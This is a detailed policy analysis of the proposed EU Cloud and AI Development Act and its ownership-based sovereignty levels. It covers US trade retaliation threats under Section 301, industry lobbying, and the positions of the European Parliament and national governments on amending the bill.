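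Foreign providers would lose €3.8 billion in sales in 2030 if they would otherwise have won 85% (about their present market share) of the €4.48 billion that levels 3 and 4 would reserve that year. They would recover some of this in licence fees from companies like Bleu. ECIPE estimates that public bodies would pay an average of €3.3 billion more a year. The two amounts can't meaningfully be added, because the first is revenue lost by foreign companies and the second is extra spending by European governments.

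Only the cost to providers bears directly on discrimination. The Irish subsidiary can object that it is barred from competing because of its owner, even if the Dutch company offers the ministry the same price and the move costs nothing. A government can breach the WTO's procurement agreement by favouring its own suppliers even if it loses no money by doing so. Conversely, a law requiring every public body to replace its cloud software every three years would be very expensive but would not discriminate against anyone.

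The costs to users matter in judging whether the policy is wise, and Europeans can object to them without caring about American companies' sales. CCIA Europe warns taxpayers about the cost in the same press release in which it calls the rules discriminatory, but the €115 billion figure is not evidence that they discriminate.

The results in the second version of the Commission's impact assessment depended partly on the assumption that European providers would gain market share. Those gains would come largely at the expense of foreign companies. The more the Commission's economic case depends on them, the harder it is to describe the foreign companies' losses as a side effect of protecting public order.

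Users' costs could also matter indirectly in a trade dispute. If the United States proposed customer-held encryption keys as a less restrictive alternative to excluding foreign providers, the EU would find it hard to reject them as too expensive after accepting billions of euros in migration costs.

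## How the Act became part of the transatlantic trade dispute

The United States can retaliate against the Act without first winning a case at the World Trade Organization, because a 1974 American law lets the administration decide for itself that a foreign rule is discriminatory and respond with tariffs. The administration had threatened to do this over several EU digital rules before the Commission proposed the Act in June 2026. American business groups publicly criticised the proposal before the US government did, and most of the government's threats still concern other EU laws.

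### What the US government has said about the Act

The clearest official statement is Marco Rubio's cable of 23 November to American diplomats. In it, he names the Act among measures that exclude American companies. This commits the American government to the industry's main complaint, but he does not start a trade procedure or threaten a penalty.

American cloud providers had complained privately to the Commerce Department by June, according to Propp, and the department had "quietly begun engaging with European counterparts". Its requests to them are not public. It had been blunter about older EU laws. In November 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the EU would have to change its digital rules to get lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

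The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), headed by Jamieson Greer, negotiates trade agreements and investigates foreign trade barriers. Its complaints about the EU have mostly concerned the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which governs the largest digital platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online content. Propp notes that USTR tracks fines under both laws in its annual report on trade barriers, including €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €120 million for X. In earlier editions, USTR also objected to the ownership rules in drafts of the EU's cloud certification scheme, so it will probably object to level 3 too.

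Members of Congress have concentrated on the same two laws, the DMA and the DSA. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a July letter asking Donald Trump to investigate both laws for singling out American companies. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, has made the same criticism of both. Trump's posts have been about fines and taxes.

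In June, Propp suggested that the Act might not become another issue in the trade dispute, partly because the administration had not yet retaliated on behalf of technology companies. That view looks optimistic after Rubio's cable.

### The quarrel over digital rules since 2025

Trump set out the general policy in a memorandum on 21 February 2025, a month after he returned to office. He promised tariffs and other responses to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that discriminate against American companies or transfer their money to favoured local ones. He also told USTR to consider reopening investigations into digital services taxes, which countries charge on the revenue of large online companies. An accompanying White House fact sheet singled out the DMA and the DSA. The European Parliamentary Research Service cites the fact sheet as an example of growing American pressure on the EU to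 weaken its digital rules.

The memorandum imposed no tariff, but Trump has since acted on the policy. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada abandoned the tax within days. A year later he threatened EU countries planning such taxes with a 100% tariff, as Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported.

The EU and the United States reached a truce in a joint statement of 21 August 2025. The United States agreed to cap its tariffs on most EU goods at 15%. On digital trade, both sides promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions and to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also confirmed it would not make online services pay telecommunications companies for the traffic they generate. It made no promise about the DMA, the DSA or cloud procurement, and the Commission insisted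 that its right to regulate was not part of the deal.

The word "unjustified" allows the United States to argue that level 3 is the kind of barrier the EU agreed to address, and the EU to answer that public order justifies it. South Korea gave Washington a firmer commitment. Greer told a congressional hearing that Korea had "specifically agreed" not to use such laws in a discriminatory way, according to a transcript, *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026). He cannot cite an equivalent commitment from the EU. The EU also said in August 2025 that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The assurance levels are consistent with that intention because they exclude hardware, but the points for EU added value work against it.

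The joint statement is not a binding treaty, and its tariff terms have become unstable. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's biggest tariffs in early 2026, so his administration had to replace them using other laws. In July, Greer said that a new EU fine on Google created uncertainty for the deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026).

USTR had made its most specific threat in a social media post on 16 December 2025. It said that American law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services" and that the United States would use every tool available if the EU continued to hold back American service companies. It also named nine European companies that sell in the United States. TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers* lists them as Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, Publicis, SAP, Siemens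 and Spotify.

USTR made this threat almost six months before the Commission published the Act, but several of the companies would gain from the Act. SAP is one of the largest European cloud providers, Mistral develops AI models in France, and Capgemini co-founded Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology under French control. If the United States restricted their American business, they might lose more there than they gained from level 3 contracts in Europe, which gives them a reason to prefer a milder Act.

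The EU fined Google €890 million under the DMA on 23 July 2026. The next day, Trump said that the United States would open an investigation into what he called the "robbing" of American companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that he named Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon, and complained about fines worth billions of dollars.

### How a Section 301 investigation works

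Trump was referring to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. This law lets the United States act against foreign practices that it finds "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". An investigation has four stages:

1. A company or trade association files a petition, which USTR has 45 days to accept or reject. USTR can also start an investigation itself.
2. USTR asks the foreign government for consultations, invites public comments and holds a hearing.
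3. USTR decides, normally within 12 months, whether the practice breaches a trade agreement, or is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce.
4. If it finds against the foreign government, USTR chooses a response, subject to the president's direction. It can impose tariffs, suspend trade concessions, or charge fees on foreign services or restrict them. It normally has 30 days to act and can add a delay of up to 180.

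A petition could therefore take about 20 months to produce a tariff, but recent cases have gone much faster. In March 2026 USTR opened two wide-ranging investigations. *Opportunity to Comment on Foreign Trade Practices* (Townsend, Lo and colleagues, 2026) says they were intended to replace earlier tariffs. One concerned goods made with forced labour and led to tariffs on more than 60 countries by July. The other concerned excess manufacturing capacity, and in November USTR ruled against 14 economies (USTR, 2026). It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods and will take comments until 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026).

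Neither investigation covers EU digital rules. The one Trump announced in July would, but it legally begins only when USTR opens it and asks for consultations. The Center Square quotes him as promising to start "immediately", but it is unclear whether USTR has opened the investigation. He announced it as an investigation of fines on technology companies, and no one can be fined under the Act because it is not yet law. USTR would have to define the investigation more broadly, or open another, to include cloud procurement.

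Much of the preparatory argument also concerns the DMA. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that often supports the technology industry's positions, published *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) a week after the Commission proposed the Act. It outlines a DMA investigation that the United States could open if talks fail. Greer had told Congress in April that he was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". In ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), Rodrigo Balbontin welcomed Trump's announcement and said it followed a letter from 25 members of the House of Representatives.

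USTR could investigate the Act before Parliament and the national governments adopt it. USTR's *Section 301* page on digital services taxes lists a 2020 investigation of a tax that the EU was only considering. USTR closed that case in 2021 because the EU had not adopted the tax. Digital trade can also be part of a wider complaint. USTR (2025) opened an investigation of Brazil that covered digital trade and electronic payments along with ethanol and illegal deforestation. The United States has since taken action against Brazil, and in November 2026 USTR proposed changes to that action.

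Level 3 would be easy to challenge under Section 301. Under that law, a rule is discriminatory if it treats American services or investment worse than the foreign country's own. The law has no public-order exception, so USTR would decide how much weight to give a public-order defence that might succeed at the WTO. If USTR based its case on a breach of the WTO's procurement agreement, it would have to use that agreement's dispute procedure. It could try to avoid this by calling the Act discriminatory without alleging a breach.

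Tariffs are the usual penalty in Section 301 cases, but the United States has also imposed fees on services. In October 2025 it began charging Chinese ships fees at American ports, then suspended them within a month. USTR also uses penalties as bargaining tools. In 2020 it announced a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods over France's digital services tax, then suspended it before any importer had to pay.

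The EU has much more at stake than the €3.8 billion or so of cloud sales that foreign providers might lose in 2030. It sells more than €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so even one extra percentage point of tariff on those goods would cost over €5 billion a year if trade did not shrink. Carmakers and machinery companies would help pay for a policy that mainly benefits cloud companies, so governments of countries that export heavily to the United States have good reason to worry.

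However, weakening the Act might not spare the EU from tariffs. The 15% tariff that USTR proposed in November concerns manufacturing, and the 2025 threats came before the Act existed. If the administration wants tariffs for other reasons, it can find other grounds. American pressure also strengthens the Commission's argument. Propp writes that the sanctions on the International Criminal Court led Europeans to conclude that they could no longer confidently rely on American cloud companies. A threat to punish Europe's service companies is likely to have a similar effect.

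### The US Chamber's security argument

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which does not speak for the government, focused mostly on procurement and cost in its first article on the Act. A month later, Heiber (2026) argued in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* that excluding American providers from sensitive work would weaken the security partnership between the United States and Europe.

Heiber's argument depends on reciprocity. The US defence and homeland security departments have awarded European companies billions of dollars in contracts in recent years. Leonardo DRS is the only developer of key components for the Navy's ballistic missile submarines. Airbus is supplying the basic architecture for 42 military communications satellites. Thales provides electronic passport covers and the biometric and cryptographic systems used in American border checks. Heiber reasons that if the United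 States trusts European companies with such work, Europe should trust American companies with its most important cloud infrastructure.

The examples show that an ally can accept foreign ownership in very sensitive fields. But Leonardo DRS is based in Virginia, not Italy as Heiber writes, though its majority shareholder is Italian. The company operates under an agreement with the Defense Department that limits what the shareholder can see and decide, and the United States trusts it partly because of those limits. The comparison therefore better supports asking the EU to accept similar arrangements at level 3 than asking for equal access without conditions.

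Most of these contracts are also for equipment. Italy could stop supplying a submarine component, which would be serious, but it could not use the component to read the Navy's files. A cloud provider handles its customer's data every day and can stop the service within minutes. Thales's work on border systems is more like a cloud service, although Heiber does not say whether the company hosts any of the data.

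Another American argument is that Europe is targeting the wrong country. Michael Lucci, founder of State Armor, a group that campaigns against Chinese influence, told The Center Square that Europe burdens American technology companies while failing to remove risky Chinese telecommunications equipment. This criticism applies poorly to the Act, whose rule on reporting software flaws would probably exclude Chinese-owned providers even from level 1, which American providers can reach.

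The Chamber's claim that the Act helps "national champions" gets some support from an estimate by OVHcloud, a French provider that hopes to become one. Propp reports that the company has estimated it needs 15% of Europe's public-sector procurement closed to foreign competition to reach a competitive size. On the Commission's assumptions, levels 3 and 4 would reserve 10% of public demand, shared among all qualifying companies. OVHcloud's request is about scale rather than security, and it shows why American companies suspect that calls for exclusion will grow.

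### US limits on foreign cloud suppliers

After the December 2025 threat, a Commission spokesperson gave its standard reply to complaints about the EU's digital laws, saying that they "apply equally and fairly to all companies", according to TechInformed. That is a reasonable defence of the DMA, which also covers the Chinese company ByteDance, but a poor defence of level 3, which explicitly distinguishes companies by who controls them.

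A better reply is that the United States restricts foreign suppliers in its own government cloud market. Whether this is true depends on the kind of data. FedRAMP, the authorisation programme for federal agencies, covers unclassified data. At its highest grade, which is open to foreign companies, providers must keep the most sensitive data in the United States or somewhere under American jurisdiction. Defence contracts carry further restrictions:

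| | FedRAMP, highest grade | US Defense Department, sensitive unclassified data | US Defense Department, secret data | The Act, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign owner | Allowed | No general ban | Allowed only if the government accepts limits on the owner's influence | Barred, unless the Commission approves the country |
| Data location | US or a place under US jurisdiction | US or military premises, unless an official approves otherwise | US or military premises, unless an official approves otherwise | EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise |
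| Staff with access | No general nationality rule | US citizens, nationals or permanent residents | US citizens with a security clearance | EU citizens working in the EU |

The rules for classified information are the closest American equivalent to the Act's ownership test. A company needs a security clearance to hold such information, and it cannot normally get one while under foreign ownership, control or influence. American regulations define this as a foreign interest's power, "whether or not exercised", to affect the company's management or operations in ways that endanger classified information. The Act's definition of control also covers power that an owner has never used.

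The American government can accept a "special security agreement", under which a foreign owner keeps some representation on the board but has no access to protected information. For more sensitive work, it can use proxy voting by approved American citizens instead. The EU's level 3 offers neither option. The EU's staff rule is also stricter in one respect. An Indian engineer with permanent residence in Texas could generally work on the Pentagon's sensitive unclassified systems, while one with permanent residence in Eindhoven could not work on a level 3 service.

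The reply is therefore right about location and staff but only partly right about ownership. The American market is not fully open, especially for defence work. Level 3 still differs from American practice, because governments could assign it to courts, hospitals or tax offices, whose data the United States would mostly treat as unclassified.

Washington has also rejected technical safeguards when it distrusted the owner's government. TikTok offered to store American users' data with the American company Oracle, under a plan that it said had cost over $1.5 billion. Congress found this insufficient and in 2024 required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The reasoning that Chinese law could reach the parent company whatever the subsidiary promised resembles the Commission's case for level 3. But the American law applies to companies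 controlled from four countries that the United States classes as adversaries, while level 3 also excludes allies by default.

### Cloud gatekeepers and the proposed digital tax

By December the Chamber was treating the Act as one of several hostile measures, as its response to a decision under the DMA showed. The DMA imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. On 8 December 2026 the Commission made Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure the first cloud gatekeepers (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). It had opened investigations of both on 18 November 2025 and told the companies its preliminary view on 25 June 2026.

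The Commission found that AWS and Azure are the largest cloud providers in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades and have proprietary features that make it hard for customers to leave. They have six months to comply. In *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, Kirkwood (2026) explains that they must make it easier to move data and switch between software services, and that a gatekeeper can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A third investigation, into how well the DMA can deal with cloud services, is still open.

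In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) statement, Sean Heather, the Chamber's senior vice president for international regulation, called the decision exploitative. He said that companies buy cloud services for their own operations and do not rely on them to reach European consumers, so ordinary competition law should deal with any abuse. He named the proposed Act and an EU-wide digital services tax as other "concerning actions" when, he said, the EU should be reducing trade tensions.

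Heather has a point about the awkward fit, as the Commission implicitly concedes with its third investigation. But EU legislators listed cloud computing among the services the DMA covers when they adopted it in 2022, so the decision did not unexpectedly extend the law. In 2025 Britain's competition authority also found that Microsoft and Amazon held significant power in the cloud market, and recommended considering special rules for both.

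The three measures would affect American companies in different ways. The DMA decision depends on a provider's position in the market, so a European company as large and entrenched as Amazon could face the same duties. The decision does not restrict whom providers can sell to, whereas Levels 3 and 4 of the Act would bar American-owned providers of any size from some contracts. A digital services tax would take a share of revenue, usually from companies above a size threshold that few European companies reach. Evidence that one measure is discriminatory does not show that the others are, although an American exporter may reasonably add up the costs of all three.

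The tax would also be easier to block than the Act because EU governments must agree on it unanimously, which they failed to do when the Commission proposed a digital services tax in 2018. The Act needs only a qualified majority of governments and Parliament's approval. Trump's threat of a 100% tariff might persuade one or two governments to oppose the tax, which would be enough to block it but not the Act.

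The DMA decision also supports the industry's warning about the Act's costs. If proprietary features make it hard to leave Amazon and Microsoft, as the Commission found, moving public systems to European providers will be expensive. But if the DMA's obligations work, moving should become cheaper, and more customers might leave without being forced to. The Commission would then have a weaker economic case for excluding providers, though its security argument would be unaffected.

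### Other governments

No other government seems to have campaigned publicly against the Act as the United States has. The Commission held earlier talks with Britain, Japan and Switzerland, but it is unclear from those talks whether their governments approved. The June letter to EU ministers came from industry associations, and Propp mentions no protest by the Japanese, Canadian or Australian government when describing the early reactions.

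Some of these governments have a reason to negotiate quietly. Britain and Japan are plausible candidates for approval under Article 18, which would give their companies an advantage over American rivals at level 3. Attacking the Act publicly could hurt their chances of approval. The United States has little to lose by objecting publicly, because its sanctions laws would disqualify it anyway.

Under the Act, public bodies that needed level 3 could not use Proton, a Swiss provider that Europeans have used to escape American control, unless the Commission approved Switzerland. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor moved to Proton after losing his Microsoft account. Even an EU subsidiary of Proton would count as foreign-controlled. Approval seems quite likely, because Switzerland has an adequacy decision, belongs to the WTO's procurement agreement and usually adopts the EU's sanctions.

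China has more at stake in the related cybersecurity bill on "high-risk suppliers" than in the Act, because the bill could directly hurt companies such as Huawei. The Chinese government criticised the bill as protectionist in January 2026. Chinese cloud companies have much less European public business to lose, and the EU could easily answer a Chinese complaint about the Act by pointing to China's own restrictions on foreign cloud providers.

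## What the objectors, Parliament and national governments want changed

Foreign companies and governments can lobby over the Act, but only the European Parliament and the Council can amend it. Neither has adopted a position. In Parliament, the two members in charge of the bill proposed in November to make its sovereignty rules stricter, which is the opposite of what the foreign objectors want. In the Council, national governments are still discussing their amendments in private.

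### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Two committees of Parliament jointly lead on the bill. Their two rapporteurs, the members who draft each committee's position, have written a single draft report with more than 80 amendments. They had presented it by 11 November, when Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) covered it. Other members can add their own amendments before both committees vote on the report.

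The other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate for them. In July, Magenta (2026) reported in *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing* that the Socialists and Democrats had chosen Nicola Zingaretti, who heads the Italian Democratic Party's delegation.

In the Council, the country holding the six-month presidency drafts the compromises. Ireland has produced two sets of amendments to various parts of the Act. Neither was public on 8 December, when *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026) described them. Lithuania takes over from Ireland on 1 January, and Greece follows on 1 July. Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators will meet the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to agree on one text.

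The target for final adoption is late 2027, according to Jones Day, which advises companies to treat the core of the framework as highly likely to pass. That date, about 18 months after the proposal, looks optimistic, because the Digital Markets Act took 21 months and the Data Act 22, and neither divided governments over the ownership of companies. Even if Parliament and the Council meet the target, governments would have until late 2028 to finish their first assessments, so American providers are unlikely to lose existing contracts because of the Act before then.

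### Lobbying before the proposal

In May 2025, four political parties in the European Parliament were preparing to ask the Commission to define a "sovereign cloud" and explain how the planned Act would use the idea (Newman, 2025, *US cloud providers face more pressure as EU lawmakers urge digital sovereignty*). In early 2026, the centre-right European People's Party, the Social Democrats, the Liberals and the Greens adopted a resolution calling for an ambitious Act (heise online, *Digital liberation*). Those four groups hold about 450 of Parliament's 720 seats.

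On the American side, CCIA Europe (2025) also responded early, answering the Commission's consultation in July 2025 with 12 recommendations. The first two were faster permits for data centres and changes to zoning rules. It also asked for an open environment in which Europeans could use the best technology available. The Commission largely granted the request on permits, through the acceleration zones and their 12-month deadline, but gave the association much less on openness.

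European providers, by contrast, campaigned to reduce reliance on foreign companies. On 17 March 2026, chief executives representing 25 cloud and digital companies wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen before a meeting with her. They proposed five principles for the Act and saw a chance to reduce "the growing dominance of overseas players", according to CISPE's *Put Cloud Sovereignty, Resilience, and Fair Competition at the Heart of CADA* (2026). Two days before the proposal's publication, 13 European cloud providers joined some members of Parliament and campaign groups in backing the Commission, according to Reuters' *European cloud providers back EU push to cut reliance on US tech* (2026).

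On 21 April a senior official said that the bill faced strong lobbying from both inside and outside the Commission (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU cloud law faces strong lobbying despite momentum, senior official says*). The official said the intention was to make sovereignty well defined and measurable because of growing concern about "kill switches", the power to shut down a service from abroad. The official added that the intention was not to exclude companies.

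Sceptical departments had little time to act on the final text. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board cleared the impact assessment submitted on 30 April, but told the department in charge to make further revisions before launching the interservice consultation, in which other departments comment on a draft. The Commission published the bill on 3 June, so the consultation and final approval had to fit into less than five weeks. Departments could have argued informally for months before that.

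The published bill only partly matches the official's description. Its four levels make sovereignty measurable, but levels 3 and 4 exclude companies because of their owners. Reuters described the result more accurately when it reported that the Commission wanted European companies "rather than U.S. rivals" to serve sensitive public tenders.

It is harder to establish whether lobbying changed the text, but the Commission's published documents contain traces of earlier drafts. The Commission rewrote the EU added value criterion in a way that disadvantaged Canadian and Korean suppliers. The change followed a question from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board and, as far as the documents show, not a request from European industry. If the impact assessment reflects an older draft, the rules on moving existing services became harsher for the American companies that hold most current contracts. The article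 on open-source software probably became milder, which would benefit Microsoft and Germany's SAP.

Two of the three changes worked against foreign suppliers. The foreign objectors may have won other concessions, such as the exemption for hardware or the approval route for friendly countries, but there is no good evidence that they did.

### Requests to open levels 3 and 4

CCIA Europe published a position paper, *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work* (2026), on 8 October. Its subtitle, "Expanding capacity, preserving choice", reflects CCIA Europe's position since June, when it began calling for more data centres and opposing ownership rules.

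To satisfy that objection completely, Parliament and the Council would have to delete the ban on foreign control from the criteria for levels 3 and 4 in Annex II. The Irish subsidiary of an American hyperscaler could then seek level 3 by proving that its parent cannot interfere, as it already can at level 2. It would still fail level 4 unless Parliament and the Council also dropped the rule against foreign-controlled software. Companies from Japan, Britain and Canada would gain the same right without waiting for the Commission to approve their countries under Article 18, which would then have no purpose. Chinese-owned providers would gain little, since the rule on early reports of software flaws would probably still disqualify them at level 1.

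A complete deletion seems very unlikely to pass in Parliament, because European providers would lose the only part of the market that the bill reserves for them and the Commission would lose its main answer to the CLOUD Act. A narrower amendment could let a foreign owner hand its voting rights to approved EU citizens, much as the United States allows with its own citizens for some classified contracts. This would help only companies willing to own a European subsidiary without controlling it.

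Bitkom, whose members include German technology companies and the German subsidiaries of American ones, takes a middle position. It makes three requests, each of which would affect a different article of the proposal: the levels should follow the sensitivity of each use, the criteria should be "objective, transparent and verifiable", and the market should be open to trusted partners "without diluting the framework".

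Tying the level to the use would mean correcting Article 30 so that an upper level applied only to a ministry's listed activities, not to everything it buys. Every foreign provider that can reach level 1 or 2 would gain, and the American hyperscalers would gain most. The Commission says it intended this result, so the change should be among the easiest to obtain.

Verifiable criteria would matter most at level 2, where the result for a foreign-owned company depends heavily on the auditor's judgement. A precise test would let an American company know before it invested whether it could pass. Legislators could write the test so that a provider qualifies if only the customer holds the encryption keys, or so that no subsidiary of an American company qualifies.

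Openness to trusted partners depends on Article 18. If legislators removed its conditions on access to cloud markets and public contracts, an ally could win approval on security grounds alone. Accepting other proof of data protection in place of an adequacy decision would help Australia, which has no such decision. Neither change would admit American companies to level 3, because the United States would still fail the condition on sanctions. Bitkom does not define a trusted partner, so one government could have Japan in mind and another the United States.

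### Telecommunications companies and data centres

Connect Europe (2026), the association of Europe's large telecommunications operators, asks in its November paper for "ambitious but proportionate sovereignty requirements". Its members would like the public contracts that ambitious requirements would stop American companies from winning, but many of them resell American cloud services and would struggle to meet the strictest criteria. Proportionate rules at level 3 would help both these members and the American companies that license technology to them.

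The association has another reason to be careful about the private sector: its members own critical networks and are among the heaviest users of cloud services. The Commission could therefore use its power under Article 31 to make them assess their own suppliers. An operator that wins a ministry's contract through the Act might then have to replace the American software in its own network.

Connect Europe's most specific request concerns data centres, a part of the bill that foreign companies have hardly objected to. It wants the Commission, when designating strategic projects under Article 14, to consider how much a project adds to technological sovereignty, provider diversity and "resilient European-controlled cloud and AI capacity". It fears that a few very large companies will otherwise take the land and electricity in the acceleration zones and crowd out smaller rivals.

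Amazon could still build data centres in Europe under the amendment, but their ownership would put them at a disadvantage when competing for strategic status. Connect Europe also proposes faster permits for all projects, inside or outside the zones, including renovations and the small "edge" sites that operators can install in old telephone exchanges. Faster permits would treat European and foreign builders alike, but its request to channel financial support towards European telecommunications operators would favour European companies.

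### Requests to reserve more of the market

CISPE supports level 3, whose definition matches its own framework for sovereign clouds, but wants legislators to close the gap in the definition of subcontractors. That change would stop American companies from reaching sensitive customers through a European reseller, though they could probably still do so by licensing their software to an independent European operator, as Microsoft does to Bleu.

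The advisory European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, recommends strengthening two of the purchasing rules. One change would give the EU added value criterion in Article 32 "significant weight".

If the justice ministry doubled the Commission's suggested maximum of 15 points to 30 and kept 45 for price, a European bid that earned all 30 could cost almost three times as much as a technically equal American bid that earned none, and still win. With a maximum of 15, it could cost almost 50% more. Any foreign company that develops its technology outside the EU would also be at a greater disadvantage. Other governments would have more reason to complain that the criterion breaches the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement.

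The committee would also make it a "shared requirement" that a quarter of cloud and AI purchasing go to innovative small companies, which Article 33 sets only as an objective. If governments enforced it, Amazon and Microsoft would lose sales, as would SAP and Deutsche Telekom, while a small Canadian company could gain. The European Committee of the Regions, which speaks for local and regional governments, is preparing its own opinion under René Jansen, a Dutch member, according to its *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act*. Parliament and the Council need not follow either committee.

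Eurosmart (2026), an association of the digital security industry, goes further than any of these. Its Amendment 10 would require organisations in highly critical sectors, such as energy and banking, to assess the effects of foreign dependence and to use cloud services recognised at level 3 or 4. This would write into the law a requirement that the Commission might otherwise impose later through Article 31. If companies in these sectors account for a fifth of private demand, they will spend about €55 billion on the cloud in 2030. Reserving all of it for services at those levels would close a market about 12 times as large as the €4.48 billion that the Commission expects from public buyers. American-owned banks in Europe might also have to stop using American-owned clouds.

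Eurosmart also wants the bill to explain how private organisations can use the levels voluntarily. This is a much smaller change, and a foreign provider recognised at level 2 could benefit by showing that recognition to private customers.

Warso and Irion propose letting public bodies choose higher levels for themselves. Because this would be optional, its effect would depend on how many bodies chose a higher level.

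### The draft report in Parliament

The co-rapporteurs say they sought a balance between "a robust sovereignty framework and openness towards the market". Judging by the account of Cattan, who supports their report, most of the changes that affect foreign companies strengthen the sovereignty framework. The draft would close loopholes, make governments' risk assessments more consistent and strengthen the audits without putting European companies at a disadvantage.

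More consistent assessments would address CCIA Europe's complaint about fragmentation between 27 countries and give the hyperscalers certainty. But a uniform rule can exclude more companies than differing national rules do. A government that wants to keep its American suppliers could no longer so easily classify its police records at level 2 while a neighbouring country classified its own at level 3.

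How the audit changes would affect foreign-owned providers depends on who qualifies for relief. Lower costs for every small provider would help a small Canadian-owned company in Dublin as much as a Belgian one. If the draft eased the audit only for companies under European control, its audit rules would treat foreign-owned companies differently, which the Commission's audit rules do not.

The co-rapporteurs would make public authorities justify choosing proprietary software, whereas the Commission only wanted governments to encourage open-source software. They would also have the Commission help maintain essential open-source programs. The justification requirement would make it harder for both Microsoft and European companies such as SAP to sell proprietary software to public authorities. It would affect American companies more, mainly because they sell most of the proprietary software that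 European governments use.

Cattan says the draft tries to make private companies' obligations more consistent with those of the public sector, and argues that there is no point in exempting companies from higher assurance levels. If the final text required those levels, American-controlled providers could lose customers in banking, energy and health. The EU would also have to defend the rules under the World Trade Organization's services agreement, which would be harder.

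The co-rapporteurs also want European companies to have effective access to land and existing infrastructure when data centres expand. Like Connect Europe's request, this would add a preference for European companies to a part of the bill that American business has mostly welcomed. The idea has public support. Cattan cites a YouGov poll in seven European countries, commissioned by People vs Big Tech, in which between 60% and 80% wanted limits on large technology companies owning data centres. People vs Big Tech campaigns for such limits, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

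Other amendments treat European and foreign suppliers alike. The Commission wanted its regional AI centres to spread AI "in line with the 'AI first' principle", but Amendment 80 would have them do so where AI is "demonstrably suitable, secure and proportionate". National strategies would have to take account of electricity and water supplies. These changes might slightly reduce demand for cloud services.

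Together, the proposals would extend the treatment that foreign objectors complain about, especially if they apply to private customers. Nothing in Cattan's account suggests that the co-rapporteurs would relax the ownership rule at level 3. Members want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies while helping its own technology industry "grow and compete globally", according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). The more openly Parliament pursues this industrial aim, the easier it could be to argue in a trade dispute that the security rules are a disguised restriction on trade.

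The full Parliament may still soften the draft. The four groups behind the resolution of early 2026 agreed on an ambitious Act, but agreeing on who may host a bank's data is harder. Warborn, who wants openness outside national security, belongs to the European People's Party, the largest group.

### The national governments

Cattan urges Parliament not to accept "what the Council is seemingly trying to achieve", which suggests that the Irish amendments differ from the co-rapporteurs' draft. But he is discussing conditions on data centres and AI, so the remark is only weak evidence of how governments would treat foreign providers. The governments' conduct in related disputes is a better guide to that.

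France has argued longest for rules on ownership, and calls more generally for a "European preference" in public purchasing. Italy and Spain supported it for some time in the dispute over the EU's cloud security certificate. Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden questioned the ownership rules in a joint paper in 2022 and asked for a political debate about them. They worried about losing access to good services and about the EU's trade obligations.

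Some of these governments have since had reason to reconsider. The Netherlands, for example, blocked the American purchase of the company that operates its national identity system. A government can consistently want American companies to compete for ordinary contracts while excluding them from a few vital ones. The Act would do roughly that if its upper levels remain limited to a few contracts, so Dutch support for level 3 would not necessarily mean support for extending it to banks.

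Ireland, which holds the Council presidency until the end of December, is in an unusual position because Microsoft and Google run much of their European business from there. The presidency is supposed to mediate impartially, and the other governments can reject its drafts. It does choose the wording they start from, but Ireland's term will end long before the final negotiation.

The Council needs a qualified majority to adopt its position, meaning at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four countries with more than 35% of the population can block a text. The seven that signed the 2022 paper have about 20%, but with Germany they would have about 38%, enough to stop a text they found too protectionist. France, Italy and Spain have about 39%, so with any fourth country they could stop a text that gave up the ownership rule. These alliances are old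 and may not hold, but if they do, neither side can probably outvote the other, and Germany's choice will probably matter most.

Germany hosted a summit on digital sovereignty with France in November 2025, and it exports more goods to the United States than any other EU country. Bitkom wants openness to trusted partners without a weaker framework, which would suit a government with both interests. Legislators could achieve this by keeping the ban on foreign control at level 4 and making approval easier to obtain at level 3. British, Japanese and Swiss companies would gain from that compromise. American companies would gain only if it also changed the condition on sanctions. The Commission would probably resist that change because sanctions are one of its main reasons for proposing the rule, and under the EU treaties the Council normally needs unanimity to amend a bill against the Commission's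 wishes.
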